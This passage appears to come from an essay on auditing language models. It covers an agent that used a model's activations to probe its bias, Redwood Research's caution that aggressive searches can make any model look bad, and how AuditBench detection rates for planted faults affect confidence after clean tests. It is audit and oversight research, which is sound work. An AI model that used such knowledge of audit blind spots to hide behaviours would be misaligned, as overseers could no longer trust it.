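That is true, so this kind of inspection can't prove that two models behave alike, but it can still add evidence. We trust smoke alarms because they have gone off in past fires, and they can warn us of a new fire before anyone sees flames. The agent used the activations of the model that was skeptical of AI regulation to decide what to ask it, and the model's answers then confirmed the suspicion. Redwood Research also thinks that internals can help in this way, but warns that a determined enough search might make any model look bad.

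The fewer real faults a search would miss, the more reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. In the earlier calculation, 500 clean tests left a 14% chance of a hidden difference between two models. A search that detects 58% of such differences, the best overall rate in AuditBench, would lower this chance to about 6.5% if it found nothing and never raised false alarms. With a detection rate of 22%, the average for the hardest models in that set, the chance would still be about 11%. Both figures are right only if accidental faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and researchers can't check that by counting how many planted faults a search finds.
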